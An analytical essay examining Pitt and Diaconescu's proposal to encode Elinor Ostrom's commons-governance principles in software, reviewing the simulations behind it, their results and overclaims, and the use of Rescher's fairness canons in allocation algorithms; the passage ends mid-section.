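# Jeremy Pitt and Ada Diaconescu on the algorithmic governance of common-pool resources

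## What does the chapter propose, and what problem is it meant to solve?

*The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, a short 2014 chapter by the computer scientists Jeremy Pitt and Ada Diaconescu, describes how groups of programs, and eventually groups of people, might use software to manage what they share. Pitt was a Reader in Intelligent Systems at Imperial College London and Diaconescu an assistant professor at Telecom ParisTech; both worked on systems that organise and adapt themselves. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pooled energy supply, is hard to fence off, and what one user takes leaves less for the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, had described how some communities keep such resources going for generations under rules they make themselves. Pitt and Diaconescu propose writing the principles behind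 those rules into software, so that a group can govern its resource without handing it to a central authority or dividing it into private property. In this arrangement, which they call algorithmic self-governance, the software applies rules that the group's members choose and can change.

### A shared pool with nobody in charge

The proposal grew out of an engineering problem in open systems. Pitt and Diaconescu use this term for networks of agents (software components that each act for themselves) that anyone may join, with no central controller and no guarantee that members obey the rules. Their examples are sensor networks, networks of vehicles, and cloud and grid computing. Such networks form on the fly, so they run into situations that no designer foresaw. The agents have to pool processor time, battery power or memory because none of them could reach its goals alone. An agent can cheat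 by taking more than its allocation, or by taking only its allocation but putting nothing back, which is free riding. For example, if battery-powered sensors relay one another's messages, a sensor that sends its own messages but refuses to relay the others' will outlast them, and eventually too few sensors will be left to carry any messages.

The best-known account of this trap is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons this way, so they all add animals and together ruin the pasture.

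Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, gives a numerical version of the story with two herders. If both limit their grazing, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

Policy analysts had two standard remedies, government control and private ownership, and Ostrom quoted advocates of each who called theirs the only way. She thought both camps claimed too much. Suppose an authority fines overgrazers 2 units. If it never makes a mistake, a lone overgrazer earns 9 instead of 11, and holding back becomes the better choice. But if it judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it also fines 30 per cent of the innocent. When one herder holds back, the other can then expect 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 from holding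 back too, and 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6 from overgrazing. Overgrazing is again the better choice, and the herders end up worse off than with no authority, because they ruin the meadow and pay fines as well. In her example the authority has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Splitting the meadow into private plots also has problems. Rain may fall on one half this year and on the other half the next, and with fish or flowing water it is unclear what a private share would consist of.

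Pitt and Diaconescu hold that neither remedy is available to the engineer. They say so in a single sentence, with an "of course", and the exclusion is mostly a matter of definition, because a network with a controller that allocates memory is not an open system as they use the term. (This makes cloud computing an odd item on their list, since a commercial cloud usually has an owner who allocates its capacity.) They offer no separate argument against privatisation, but an obvious one is that if each agent keeps its own battery and processor to itself, the agents lose the pool they needed.

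The third option, which Ostrom said the policy literature had almost totally ignored, is for the herders to negotiate a contract among themselves and split the cost of enforcing it. Each then keeps 10 units minus their share of that cost. Either can refuse a bad contract, so neither risks anything worse than the original outcome. They also know the meadow and see each other's herds, unlike a distant official. Pitt and Diaconescu's proposal is close to this game, with software doing much of the enforcing.

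Hardin was closer to this option than the chapter suggests. Pitt and Diaconescu present his analysis as implying that users cannot solve the problem themselves. But the only coercion Hardin recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and in a later article for Econlib, *Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that ruin is inevitable in an "unmanaged" commons. His disagreement with Ostrom is largely about who can manage a commons.

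### What Ostrom found

Her evidence was a set of institutions, the youngest more than a century old and the oldest more than a thousand years old. One was in Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. A 1517 regulation barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. Checking took little extra work because the village already counted the cows on arrival to determine each family's share of the cheese. Such a case would appeal to a programmer because the rule has an input, a limit, a test and a penalty.

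Pitt and Diaconescu describe Ostrom's fieldwork as ranging from irrigation in Spain to "fisheries in Switzerland" and forests in Japan. The reference to Swiss fisheries is a slip. The people of the Swiss village of Törbel shared alpine meadows, forests, waste land, irrigation systems and paths, and Haller's account of Swiss commons in general also emphasizes alpine pastures and forests. The anthropologist Robert Netting, not Ostrom, did the fieldwork in Törbel. Neither point affects the argument, which depends only on the existence of such institutions.

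How often people succeed matters more. Pitt and Diaconescu write that people "tend to co-operate" in these situations, but add that some communities devise an institution and still lose the resource. Ostrom was more guarded, writing in a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) that some users, "but not all", put effort into making rules, follow them even when this leaves them worse off, watch one another and punish offenders.

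She had first looked for particular rules that all the successful cases shared, but found none. The cases did have eight more general features in common, which she called design principles. The table shows her version beside the chapter's.

| Principle | Ostrom | Pitt and Diaconescu |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. | The same. |
| 2. Congruence | Rules on taking fit local conditions and match what users must put in as labour, materials or money. | Rules fit the local environment, including the kind of members. |
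| 3. Participation | Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. | Those whom the rules affect help to write and adopt them. |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are users or answer to them. | Members, or agencies they appoint, check that members comply. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and the context of the offence. | Penalties are proportional to its seriousness. |
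| 6. Conflicts | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. | The same, with prevention added. |
| 7. Autonomy | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions. | No external authority can overrule the rules that members agree. |
| 8. Nesting | Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers. | Several layers of governance sit within larger systems. |

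The gap is widest in the seventh row, which Ostrom headed "minimal recognition of rights to organize". She explained in Ingram and Hong that a group the state does not recognise can change its rules only by unanimous agreement, because anyone who loses a vote can call in the authorities against the rest. Recognition lets the group decide without unanimity, but the group remains subject to law, and Ostrom expected national legislatures and courts to keep shaping the rules that local users follow. Pitt and Diaconescu turn this modest protection into immunity. They repeated the wording with David Bollier, a writer on the commons, in Technology and Society's *Technology for Collective Action* (2017), so it was not a slip made in haste. The stronger version is harmless in a network of agents, where a designer can grant immunity with a line of code, but a street that pools its electricity cannot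 exempt itself from electricity law.

In the second row, Pitt and Diaconescu's list leaves out users' contributions. Ostrom's congruence principle had two requirements, that rules fit local conditions and that what users take fits what they give, and in the 2009 chapter she renamed the whole principle after the second. Among the Philippine irrigation groups in her book, three supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials and received 55 per cent of the water, the next three supplied 30 per cent and received 25, and the last three supplied 22 per cent and received 20. Matching benefits to contributions in this way is a rough standard of fairness, and users will abandon rules that they think inequitable. Pitt and Diaconescu observe, correctly, that software agents have no sense of fairness to fall back on. They take one from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, although Ostrom's principle already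 contained part of what they needed.

In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of them was necessary for success. In 2009 she reported on 33 studies by other scholars, which her student Michael Cox had coded. Twenty-four supported the principles moderately or strongly, four were neutral and five were negative, one of them strongly. Pitt and Diaconescu cite a later review by Cox and two colleagues as confirming the principles with minor adjustments. This is respectable support for the principles, but only as applied to villages, forests and canals.

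### From villages to code and back to people

Pitt and Diaconescu call their method sociologically inspired computing. An engineer with a problem first studies how people handle a similar one, using a theory from the social sciences. The engineer then restates that theory in mathematics or formal logic and turns the result into an algorithm for the original problem.

Ostrom's theory suits the second step unusually well. She defined an institution as a set of working rules that determine who may decide what, which actions are required, allowed or forbidden, what procedure people must follow, and what each person gets as a result. She also sorted the rules into levels. Operational rules govern daily use, such as when to cut timber and how much. Collective-choice rules govern how users make and change the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who takes part in that process. Ostrom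 compared this nesting of rules to the nesting of computer languages.

One part of her definition fits software less well. Working rules are the rules people actually follow and enforce, which can differ a good deal from the written law. In a network of agents the two are the same, because the agents run the written rules. But if people's practice drifts from the written rules, a program that applies those rules will not detect the change.

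By 2014 Pitt and other colleagues had applied the method in simulations, in which agents governed by Ostrom's first six principles sustained a shared resource and, in later work, divided it fairly over time by weighing several kinds of claim. The chapter turns from agents to people, and asks whether designers can put the same rules into socio-technical systems, where people deal with computing infrastructure or with one another through it. Pitt and Diaconescu say that their formalised rules "are not models of how human social systems work", and they set aside whether the rules predict or explain human conduct.

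If the simulations do not model people, their success gives no direct reason to expect the rules to work with people. The case for that has to rest on the villages Ostrom studied, and on the hope that whatever made the rules work there still holds when they are written as code.

### Three places to use it

Pitt and Diaconescu describe three applications. One is a community energy system, in which neighbouring households with solar panels or small wind turbines feed a common pool and the software works out who draws how much. One home's surplus can then cover another's shortage. When demand threatens to cause a power cut, the households can reduce their use together.

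The second application is the open-plan office, where the pooled resource is the "ambience". Inconsiderate behaviour depletes it and considerate behaviour restores it. The office workers themselves decide what counts as antisocial, and the system helps them detect violations, apologise and forgive. Pitt and Diaconescu had built a prototype for this application, but they do not report one for the other two.

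The third concerns data from people's phones. A traffic service, for example, may infer congestion from the location and acceleration of thousands of phones, while their owners gain little and worry about who sees the data and for how long. Pitt and Diaconescu would treat the data as a commons, where contributors set the terms of access and receive a fair return in the form of service.

Energy fits the definition of a common-pool resource exactly, because a kilowatt-hour that one house uses is no longer available to the others. Office calm fits loosely, as a figure of speech that may still be useful. Data hardly fits at all, because one company can use a location record and leave it intact for the next. The phone owners lack control and a share of the benefit, and a remedy for depletion would not obviously give them either. Pitt, Diaconescu and Bollier conceded in Technology and Society that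 Ostrom's principles are difficult to apply to non-physical shared resources, such as data.

### A layer between the person and the outcome

Törbel managed this with an official and a headcount, but Pitt and Diaconescu think communities have reason to use software because technology changes faster than traditional institutions can adapt. They call this an "institution lag", extending the legal term "law lag", which describes technology outrunning the rules that govern it. Since information technology causes the rapid change, they reason, it may also be the best means of keeping up, and perhaps the only feasible one. This inference is weak, because the technology that causes a problem isn't necessarily the best means of solving it. The chapter also contains no case of an institution that failed because it adapted too slowly.

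Pitt and Diaconescu propose a layer of software-supported rules, which they call the meso-level, between the micro-level and the macro-level. Individuals organise themselves and adapt to one another at the micro-level, but their combined actions may ruin the resource at the macro-level, even though nobody wanted that. The meso-level is meant to make the collective result serve what the majority of the community regards as its own best interests.

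The members decide how to share the resource, who belongs, and what happens to those who break the rules. The software does the routine work of managing membership within the boundaries the members set, checking whether each participant complies, applying the sanctions, and protecting the system from outside interference. It also reports, in a form people can understand, how fair the results are for each participant and for the group. Pitt and Diaconescu emphasize this feedback because members cannot sensibly revise their rules without seeing the effects. They also ask that the system be stable and resilient and that it preserve privacy, safety and security, but they do not say how to achieve this.

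Automatic sanctions are the part of this design furthest from Ostrom's cases. In many of those cases, the first penalty was too small to deter anyone. Ostrom wrote in Ingram and Hong that she came to see it more as information, from which the offender learned that others had noticed and still trusted him. He might have made a mistake or been in difficulty. Software can easily charge a small first fine, but it may not be able to recognise a bad year, and the chapter's fifth principle leaves out the word "context".

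Pitt and Diaconescu warn that speed also has drawbacks. Members with "algorithmic controls at their fingertips" may feel bound to renegotiate endlessly, and people may prefer a stable and somewhat unfair arrangement to a fair one that keeps upsetting their standard of living. Ostrom had argued that rules let people know what to expect of each other, and that every change reduces this predictability. In her account, deeper rules are harder to change, which adds to stability. Software that makes every level of rules equally easy to edit would remove this source of stability, so a designer would have to restore it deliberately.

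Pitt and Diaconescu address the problem of scale with the holarchy, an idea they trace to Arthur Koestler in the 1960s. It is a nested organisation in which each unit is autonomous and also part of a larger unit. In the energy example, a household might belong to a street and the street to a district, each with its own rules. If a street can repair a fault itself, the fault stays there and the district does not need to act. They think such a structure is essential for large systems, but they support the claim by analogy with organisms, societies and economies, and report no test of it.

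They also name the central difficulty, that each community has its own aims and idea of fairness but also serves the aims of a larger one. Their wording of the seventh principle makes this worse, because it means no external authority can overrule a community, while a unit in a holarchy follows the control commands of the level above it. Ostrom's weaker version avoids this conflict. The Swiss pasture associations in her book ran their own affairs inside a village, a canton and a federation, all of which accepted them as legitimate.

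### The platform that was to carry it

The chapter appeared in *From Bitcoin to Burning Man and Beyond*, a collection of fifteen essays that Bollier edited with John Clippinger. Clippinger and the MIT professor Alex Pentland had founded the book's publisher, ID3 (the Institute for Data-Driven Design), a Boston nonprofit with ties to the MIT Media Lab. According to the mission statement in P2P Foundation's *Institute for Data-Driven Design*, ID3 wanted people to control their own data and online identities and, on that basis, to set up "trusted, self-healing digital institutions". The book served that aim, and Bollier's announcement of it, in Resilience's *From Bitcoin to Burning Man and Beyond* (2014), also introduced Open Mustard Seed, ID3's new open-source software for collecting personal information and sharing it selectively and securely.

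Pitt and Diaconescu discuss the platform in one sentence. They call a platform of this kind crucial because it would let designers balance stability against responsiveness, but they do not explain how it would run Ostrom's rules.

Open Mustard Seed did not last long enough to show whether it could do this. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, one of the project's modules was last changed on October 24, 2014, two months after Bollier announced the book. Hardjono, Deegan and Clippinger (2014) had named Patrick Deegan as the project's lead architect. In an undated forum thread, *What do you guys think of Open Mustard Seed?*, a founder of the project, evidently Clippinger, wrote that Deegan had not been connected with ID3 for nearly a year, and asked what code he was using and who was supporting it. The nonprofit behind ID3 reported revenue of $85,932 for the year to April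 2016 and none for 2024, according to tax filings compiled by Civic Intelligence. Granted AI, a directory of grant-makers, now lists the nonprofit's purpose as creating a "commons-based blockchain protocol".

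## Can Ostrom's principles be written as software, and do they keep a resource going?

The case for software that applies Ostrom's rules rests mainly on one earlier study, published in a computing journal in December 2012. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote the first six of her eight principles in formal logic. They then built a simulated commons and switched the principles on a few at a time to see how long the shared pool would last. They use the term "electronic institution" for an arrangement like this, in which software applies rules written in a formal language.

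Pitt and Diaconescu describe the study in one paragraph. They say the logic ran directly as a program, but the program was a hand-written translation of the logic. They also say the agents did better the more principles they followed, but adding principles helped only in some conditions, and in one it ruined every institution.

### Rules as facts and events

The logic is the Event Calculus, which Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes a situation through facts, each of which holds from the event that starts it until an event that ends it. If an agent joins at time 3 and nobody expels it, the program can infer that it is still a member at time 20. From a dated list of events, the program can work out who belongs at any moment, which rules are in force and what each agent may do.

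Pitt and colleagues combine this with institutionalised power, which lets the holders of certain roles make something official by performing a particular act. A registrar, for example, marries two people by pronouncing them married, but the same words have no effect when spoken by someone who does not hold that office. In the simulated institution, only members' demands for resources count, and demands from anyone else are "noise".

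An agent can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Under one version of the rules, the gatekeeper, the agent that controls membership, has the power to expel any member but has permission only when that member's sanctions have reached a set level. An expulsion without permission would still take effect, but the gatekeeper would have broken a rule. The other two offices are the monitor, which reports who has taken too much, and the head, which holds ballots, allocates resources, punishes offenders and hears appeals.

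Under the voting rule, an agent has the power to vote on an issue if the ballot is open, the agent is a member, and it has not yet voted on that issue. The software puts the vote on one list and the voter's name on another, sorted list, so that nobody can easily match the two. Once the head has closed the ballot, it must declare the result that the votes and the agreed counting method produce. Suppose the allocation rule is a queue, in which agents receive all they ask for, in order, until the pool runs out. If most votes are for rationing, the head declares it the winner and it replaces the queue. Members can change the counting method by the same procedure.

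A head that declared the wrong winner would breach its obligation but face no penalty, because taking too much is the only offence in the rules.

### From a demand to an appeal

One case shows how the principles on monitoring, sanctions and disputes work together. The order of events follows an example in the study, but the amounts are added for illustration. Rationing is in force, with a ration of 40 units.

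A member demands 48 units. It has the power to do so because of its membership, and because it has made no other demand in this round and is not under sanction. The head allocates 40, as the rule obliges it to, but the member takes 48. The monitor reports this, and because the member took more than its allocation, the report raises its offence count from 0 to 1. The head now has the power to raise the member's sanction level to 1, which would remove its power to make demands.

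The member can appeal. If the head upholds the appeal, the offence count and the sanction level both return to 0. If the head rejects it, both stay at 1. The head can lift the sanction later, but the offence remains on record, and a second offence can lead to expulsion.

The head hears appeals against its own punishments. It also has little basis for deciding them, because Pitt and colleagues assume that the monitor never makes a mistake. In the simulation, an appeal succeeds if the monitor has not reported the member in the previous 30 steps, so a first offender who appeals always wins. This does little harm if the monitor checks a tenth of the members at every step, since the chance of checking a given member again within 30 steps is about 96 per cent. If it checks only one member in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and a member that cheated constantly could keep winning its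 appeals.

### What happened in the simulated commons

The simulation had 120 agents, of which 100 were members. The pool started full, at its maximum of 10,000 units. Its refill rate changed every 50 steps. Lean periods brought up to 3,500 units a step, moderate ones up to 4,500, and good ones more. Each member asked for an average of 50 units in nine steps out of ten, so together they wanted about 4,500 a step. The refill in a lean period could not meet this demand, so members had to draw on a reserve from earlier periods or take less.

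An institution ended when its pool fell below zero or it had no members left. Pitt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 steps. Half of the 20 outsiders stole from the pool in every setting. In the harder settings, half of the members were also disobedient and could take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation. In the runs shown in the lower half of the table, another 5 per cent of members took too much or too little by accident. Welfare is the total that agents took from the pool over the institution's life, excluding the resources used for monitoring. Its theoretical maximum was about 2,002,000 units.

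| Members | Principles in force | What happened in 100 trials | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 (boundaries) | All pools ran out at about step 140. | 597,000 |
| Obedient | 1–2 (adds allocation rules) | A fifth lasted more than twice as long. | 780,000 |
| Obedient | 1–3 (adds voting) | All lasted 500 steps. | 1,993,000 |
| Half disobedient | 1–3 | Four-fifths ran out before step 140, the rest soon after step 300. | 764,500 |
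| Half disobedient | 1–4 (adds monitoring) | Very few ran out, but far more than 50 members were expelled. | 1,000,000 |
| Half disobedient | 1–5 (adds graduated sanctions) | None ran out, and many more members stayed. | 1,537,000 |
| Half disobedient | 1–6 (adds appeals) | Very few ran out, all early, and still more members stayed. | 1,581,000 |

In the lower half of the table, each added rule fixes a problem left by the previous ones. Without monitoring, cheats deplete the pool. With monitoring but no graduated sanctions, the institution expels a member for its first reported offence, and so loses careless members along with dishonest ones. With graduated sanctions, the institution suspends an offender for five steps, then ten, then fifteen, before expelling it.

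Part of this success comes from how the agents were built. A suspended agent can "revise its behaviour" when it returns, and the milder penalties work largely because offenders get that chance. The simulation assumes this response to small penalties and does not test it.

Pitt and Diaconescu say that adding principles made the agents better able to sustain the resource and keep a high membership. Welfare rises at every step in the table. But adding monitoring saved the pool by reducing membership, and adding appeals kept more members while letting a few pools run out, when none had before. These exceptions are small, but a large one appeared when the experimenters varied how often the monitor checked.

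### Too much monitoring

In further trials, Pitt and colleagues compared three levels of monitoring. They left out accidental errors, graduated sanctions and appeals. The table gives welfare in units.

| Share of members checked at each step | All members obedient | Half disobedient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,987,000 | 606,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1,829,000 | 734,000 |
| 10 per cent | 405,000 | 1,306,000 |

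When all members were obedient, adding Principle 4 with frequent monitoring exhausted the pool in every trial before step 150, whereas no pool ran out without monitoring.

Each check used 50 units of the resource, as much as a member asks for in one step. Ten checks therefore used 500 units a step, on top of average demand of about 4,500, while even a moderate refill adds no more than 4,500. When members obeyed the rules, the monitor found nobody to punish, so the checks used up resources without benefiting the institution.

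The institutions probably collapsed, instead of cutting everyone's ration by a tenth, because of the order in which the program allocates resources. It sets the ration by dividing the whole pool among the agents that ask for something, and deducts the units for monitoring only after they have taken their shares. When the pool is low, members can take nearly everything, and deducting 500 units then pushes the balance below zero, which ends the institution. An institution could usually survive a deduction of 50 units. If so, the collapse is partly a budgeting error, and an institution that set aside the units for monitoring first might have survived with smaller rations.

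Every check by the simulated monitor carries a charge, but many lasting commons avoid this expense. Ostrom describes irrigation systems in which farmers take water in turn. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to continue, but the next one is already waiting and watching, so neither spends anything extra on monitoring. In Ingram and Hong, she also cites an analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to watch one another, and the forests were in better condition where they did.

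The right amount of monitoring also depends on how honest the members are, which is what monitoring is supposed to find out. Based on the figures in the table, a group that didn't know whether all its members were obedient or half were disobedient should choose frequent checks only if it put the chance that half were disobedient above about 71 per cent. Pitt and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that an institution must learn what its members are like and adjust its rules, but they leave how to do this to later work. The 2014 chapter mentions neither the collapse nor this conclusion.

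### Self-rule or speed?

The largest gain in the study came with Principle 3, which lets members choose the allocation rule. Welfare rose from 780,000 to 1,993,000 units, and every institution lasted. This seems the most important result for a proposal about self-governance, but the comparison changed two things at once, so Principle 3 may not explain the whole gain.

Members voted at every step when Principle 3 was switched on, but when it was off, an outside authority chose the rule by the same procedure only every 50 steps. If the authority picks the queue while the pool is full and a lean period then begins, members take about 4,500 units a step while at most 3,500 come in. The pool loses at least 1,000 units a step and is empty in about ten steps, but the authority cannot act for another 40. Pitt and colleagues say the outside authority did worse because it could not respond quickly.

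The members also had little to deliberate about. Each voted for the queue when the pool looked plentiful, typically when it was more than three-quarters full, and for rationing otherwise, though its own greed also had some influence on its vote. An outside authority that checked the pool's level at every step would presumably have done about as well. Testing an authority that decides at every step and members who vote every 50 steps would have separated the explanations.

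In Ingram and Hong, Ostrom's case for participation rested on both fairness and local knowledge. The simulation partly models local knowledge but not fairness, because its agents' obedience does not depend on who made the rule.

A recent experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of voting. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had groups of five large language model agents manage a simulated fishery. The agents could write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under them for up to 12 rounds. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of these groups survived without anyone starving, against 52.5 per cent of groups that could talk but not legislate, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, hardly any group survived, whether or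 not it could legislate.

Rehm then let one agent in the starving groups enact laws without a vote, at the same point in each round. Survival was 15 per cent, against 2.5 per cent with voting. With 40 runs of each kind, the difference could be chance, but the results are no evidence that voting helped. Under voting, most laws that would have removed a member to save the rest had failed, whereas all of the single ruler's took effect. Rehm's ruler was a group member, not an outsider, and ruled only under extreme scarcity, so this does not settle what happened in the 2012 study. It does show that participation and good management do not always occur together.

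Voting also used no resources in the 2012 simulation. If each vote had used 5 units, as checking an outsider did, 100 members voting at every step would have used 500 units a step, as much as the monitoring that emptied the pool. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (2024), Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, including Pitt, treat this burden as a serious obstacle. They note that the burden of communication grows with the number of agents and the frequency of decisions, and propose that agents agree in advance on rules that automatically narrow the options.

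### What the simulation leaves out

Principle 7, the right to self-organise, holds in the simulation only because Pitt and colleagues did not model an outside authority that could interfere. They did not test Principle 8 (nesting), since each trial contained a single institution.

The simulation also idealizes its officials. The head, gatekeeper and monitor are in place from the start and never need replacing, and the monitor observes perfectly and reports honestly. The formal rules cover the appointment of gatekeepers and monitors, but not of the head, who is taken as given. The simulation does not use these appointment rules.

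More surprisingly for a study of open systems, all 100 members are there at the first step and outsiders cannot apply to join. Expelled members cannot return. The simulation therefore doesn't test the hard part of keeping a boundary in an open network, which is deciding whether to admit strangers.

Members do not contribute to the pool, because it refills from outside. This suits a reservoir better than a network of sensors that pool their batteries, and it means members cannot free-ride by failing to contribute. Pitt and colleagues cite a 2011 companion study in which agents did have to contribute. They report that self-organisation under Ostrom's principles coped even with populations initially inclined to free-ride, and performed almost as well as an ideal central controller with fully obedient agents.

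### Prolog or C++?

Pitt and Diaconescu write that the logical rules were converted into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements, and that "the specification is its own implementation". But according to the 2012 paper, Pitt and colleagues wrote the simulator in C++, turning each rule into an ordinary function by hand, and they list this first among its limitations. Running the logic directly would have needed a more efficient version of the Event Calculus, because each round involved so many events.

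Scott and colleagues (2024) confirm that simple Prolog versions of the Event Calculus were unsuitable for simulations with many agents or long histories, and that researchers therefore rewrote Ostrom's principles in conventional languages. However, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) repeated in their course slides, *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, that the protocols were "directly executed", citing the 2012 paper.

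If the translation was faithful, doing it by hand does not affect the results. It matters more for the proposal for self-governance, which appeals partly because the machine runs the same rules the members adopt. With a hand translation, the machine runs a programmer's version of those rules. Members can switch between options the programmer has provided, such as the queue and the ration, but a new kind of rule needs new code.

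Prolog would not have solved this cleanly. In a related project, Scott and colleagues found that changing the rules of a running Prolog program was slow. Pitt and Mertzani also show that rules that can alter other rules may give contradictory answers. They give two programs that contain the same statements and differ only in the order of two lines. One of the statements deletes another when the computer reaches it, and as a result the same question gets the answer "true" from one program and "false" from the other. It is still unknown whether a self-governing system with unrestricted power to amend its own rules must eventually run into contradictions of this kind. The 2012 design limits the danger by keeping the top level of rules fixed, which means that members cannot change those rules.

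### "Necessary and sufficient"

Pitt and colleagues conclude that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient conditions" for electronic institutions that last and manage a resource sustainably. Their trials contradict the claim that the principles are necessary. With obedient members, all 100 institutions lasted without monitoring, sanctions or appeals. With half the members disobedient, no pool ran out without appeals. They also added the principles in nearly the same order each time. To show that each one is necessary, they would have had to start with all six and remove them one by one.

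The claim that the principles are sufficient has better support, but the results still don't establish it. A few pools ran out with all six principles in force, and the monitoring trials show that a principle can do harm at the wrong setting. Elsewhere the paper claims more carefully that three principles are enough when members obey the rules, and that the other three become necessary when they don't. Even this holds only for the refill rates, prices and habits that the experimenters chose.

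The published abstract of *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions* (2012) keeps the unconditional version of the claim. By 2024, Pitt and Mertzani had gone further and put "necessary and sufficient", in quotation marks, under the heading of Ostrom's own fieldwork, although Ostrom had declined to call the principles necessary.

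## How would the software decide what is a fair share?

In the 2012 simulation the agents chose between a queue and a ration, neither of which depends on what an agent has contributed or gone without. A designer may expect people who write their own rules to choose ones they consider fair. Software agents have no sense of fairness, so Pitt and Diaconescu draw on Rescher's *Distributive Justice* (1966). Pitt, Didac Busquets and Sam Macbeth had already turned Rescher's theory into an algorithm and tested it in a second set of simulations.

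### Rescher's seven canons

Rescher listed seven principles, or canons, that thinkers had proposed as the whole or main test of a fair division: treating people as equals, or according to their needs, ability, effort, productive contribution, usefulness to society, or supply and demand. He argued that no canon is adequate alone. For example, if neighbours pool their solar power and share it by contribution, a house in the shade gets the least, however badly it needs heating. If they share it by need, nobody gains by installing more panels.

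Rescher proposed treating people according to all their legitimate claims, including those that count against them. A group then has to decide which claims are relevant in its situation, how to consider several at once, and what to do when they conflict. In a late preface that Gordon (2024) quotes, Rescher compared the demands of social justice to "many gears that often do not mesh smoothly".

The algorithm ranks the agents separately under each relevant canon, using only behaviour that the program can observe. Pitt and Mertzani (2024) list the measures in *Distributive Justice*, a lecture from their course on self-governing systems.

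| Canon | What the program measures | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation, frequency of allocations, and satisfaction (three separate rankings) | The agent with the least |
| Need | Average demand | The agent that has asked for the least |
| Productive contribution | Average amount put into the pool | The agent that has put in the most |
| Effort | Rounds spent as a member | The longest-serving agent |
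| Social utility | Rounds spent as head | The agent that has served most |
| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | The most compliant agent |
| Ability | Not used | – |

The second row favors modest requests because an agent could gain by exaggerating its needs, and the program cannot check what it really needs. But an agent that honestly needs a lot is then ranked behind the others, which is nearly the reverse of what people mean by treating someone according to need. Pitt, Busquets and colleagues (2014), in *Collective Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance of Socio-Technical Systems*, use the term "theory loss" for what disappears when engineers simplify a social theory to make it computable.

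Other programmers have defined the canon of need differently. In *Self-Organising Energy Demand Allocation through Canons of Distributive Justice in a microgrid*, Torrent-Fontbona, López and colleagues applied the method to small generators that compete to supply a local grid. They measured need by how dissatisfied a generator was with its past allocations, which the lecture counts under equality. Members can vote on how much weight need gets, but only after the programmer has decided how to define it.

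### From claims to a queue

The program combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the options and each rank earns points. Here the voters are the canons and the options are the agents. With three agents, first place earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. The program multiplies each canon's points by that canon's weight, a number between 0 and 1, and adds up each agent's results.

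Pitt and Mertzani give an example with three canons, each with a weight of one third.

| | Points from canon 1 | Points from canon 2 | Points from canon 3 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |

Each agent comes first under one canon. Agent 3 wins because it is never last, while agent 1 is last twice. Pitt and Diaconescu note that a Borda count is more likely than a simple majority vote to produce a consensus.

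The scores set the order of a queue, and each agent in turn receives everything it asked for until the pool is empty. If the pool holds 10 units and each agent asks for 5, agents 3 and 2 get 5 each and agent 1 gets nothing.

### Voting on the canons

At the end of each round the agents vote on the canons, again by a Borda count. Each agent ranks the canons by how many points it got from each. Agent 1 got 3 points from canon 1 and 1 from each of the other two, so it puts canon 1 first and splits the points for second and third place equally between them.

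| | Votes for canon 1 | Votes for canon 2 | Votes for canon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The average total is 6. Canon 3 is above it and gains weight, canon 1 is below it and loses weight, and canon 2 stays the same.

These votes are purely self-interested, and on their own they would lower the score of the agent that has just received nothing. Suppose canon 1 loses 0.1 of its weight, canon 3 gains 0.1, and the rankings do not change. Agent 1's score falls from 1.67 to 1.47, while the other two each gain 0.1. Agent 1 moves up again only because the rankings do change. Once agents 2 and 3 have received their units, their average allocations rise, and agent 1 ranks ahead of them under the equality canon.

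The result therefore depends heavily on the weight of equality, which the designer influences before anyone votes. In the experiments, three of the eight rankings represent equality and each of the other five canons has one, so if all rankings start with the same weight, equality starts with three eighths of the total. A designer who preferred to reward contribution could give that canon three rankings instead.

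### What the experiments found

In the experiments in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013), every agent generates some resources each round but needs more than it generates. It states a demand, contributes to the pool, receives an allocation and takes resources out. It can cheat by holding back part of what it generated, overstating its need or taking more than its allocation. These experiments add contributions, which were missing from the 2012 simulation.

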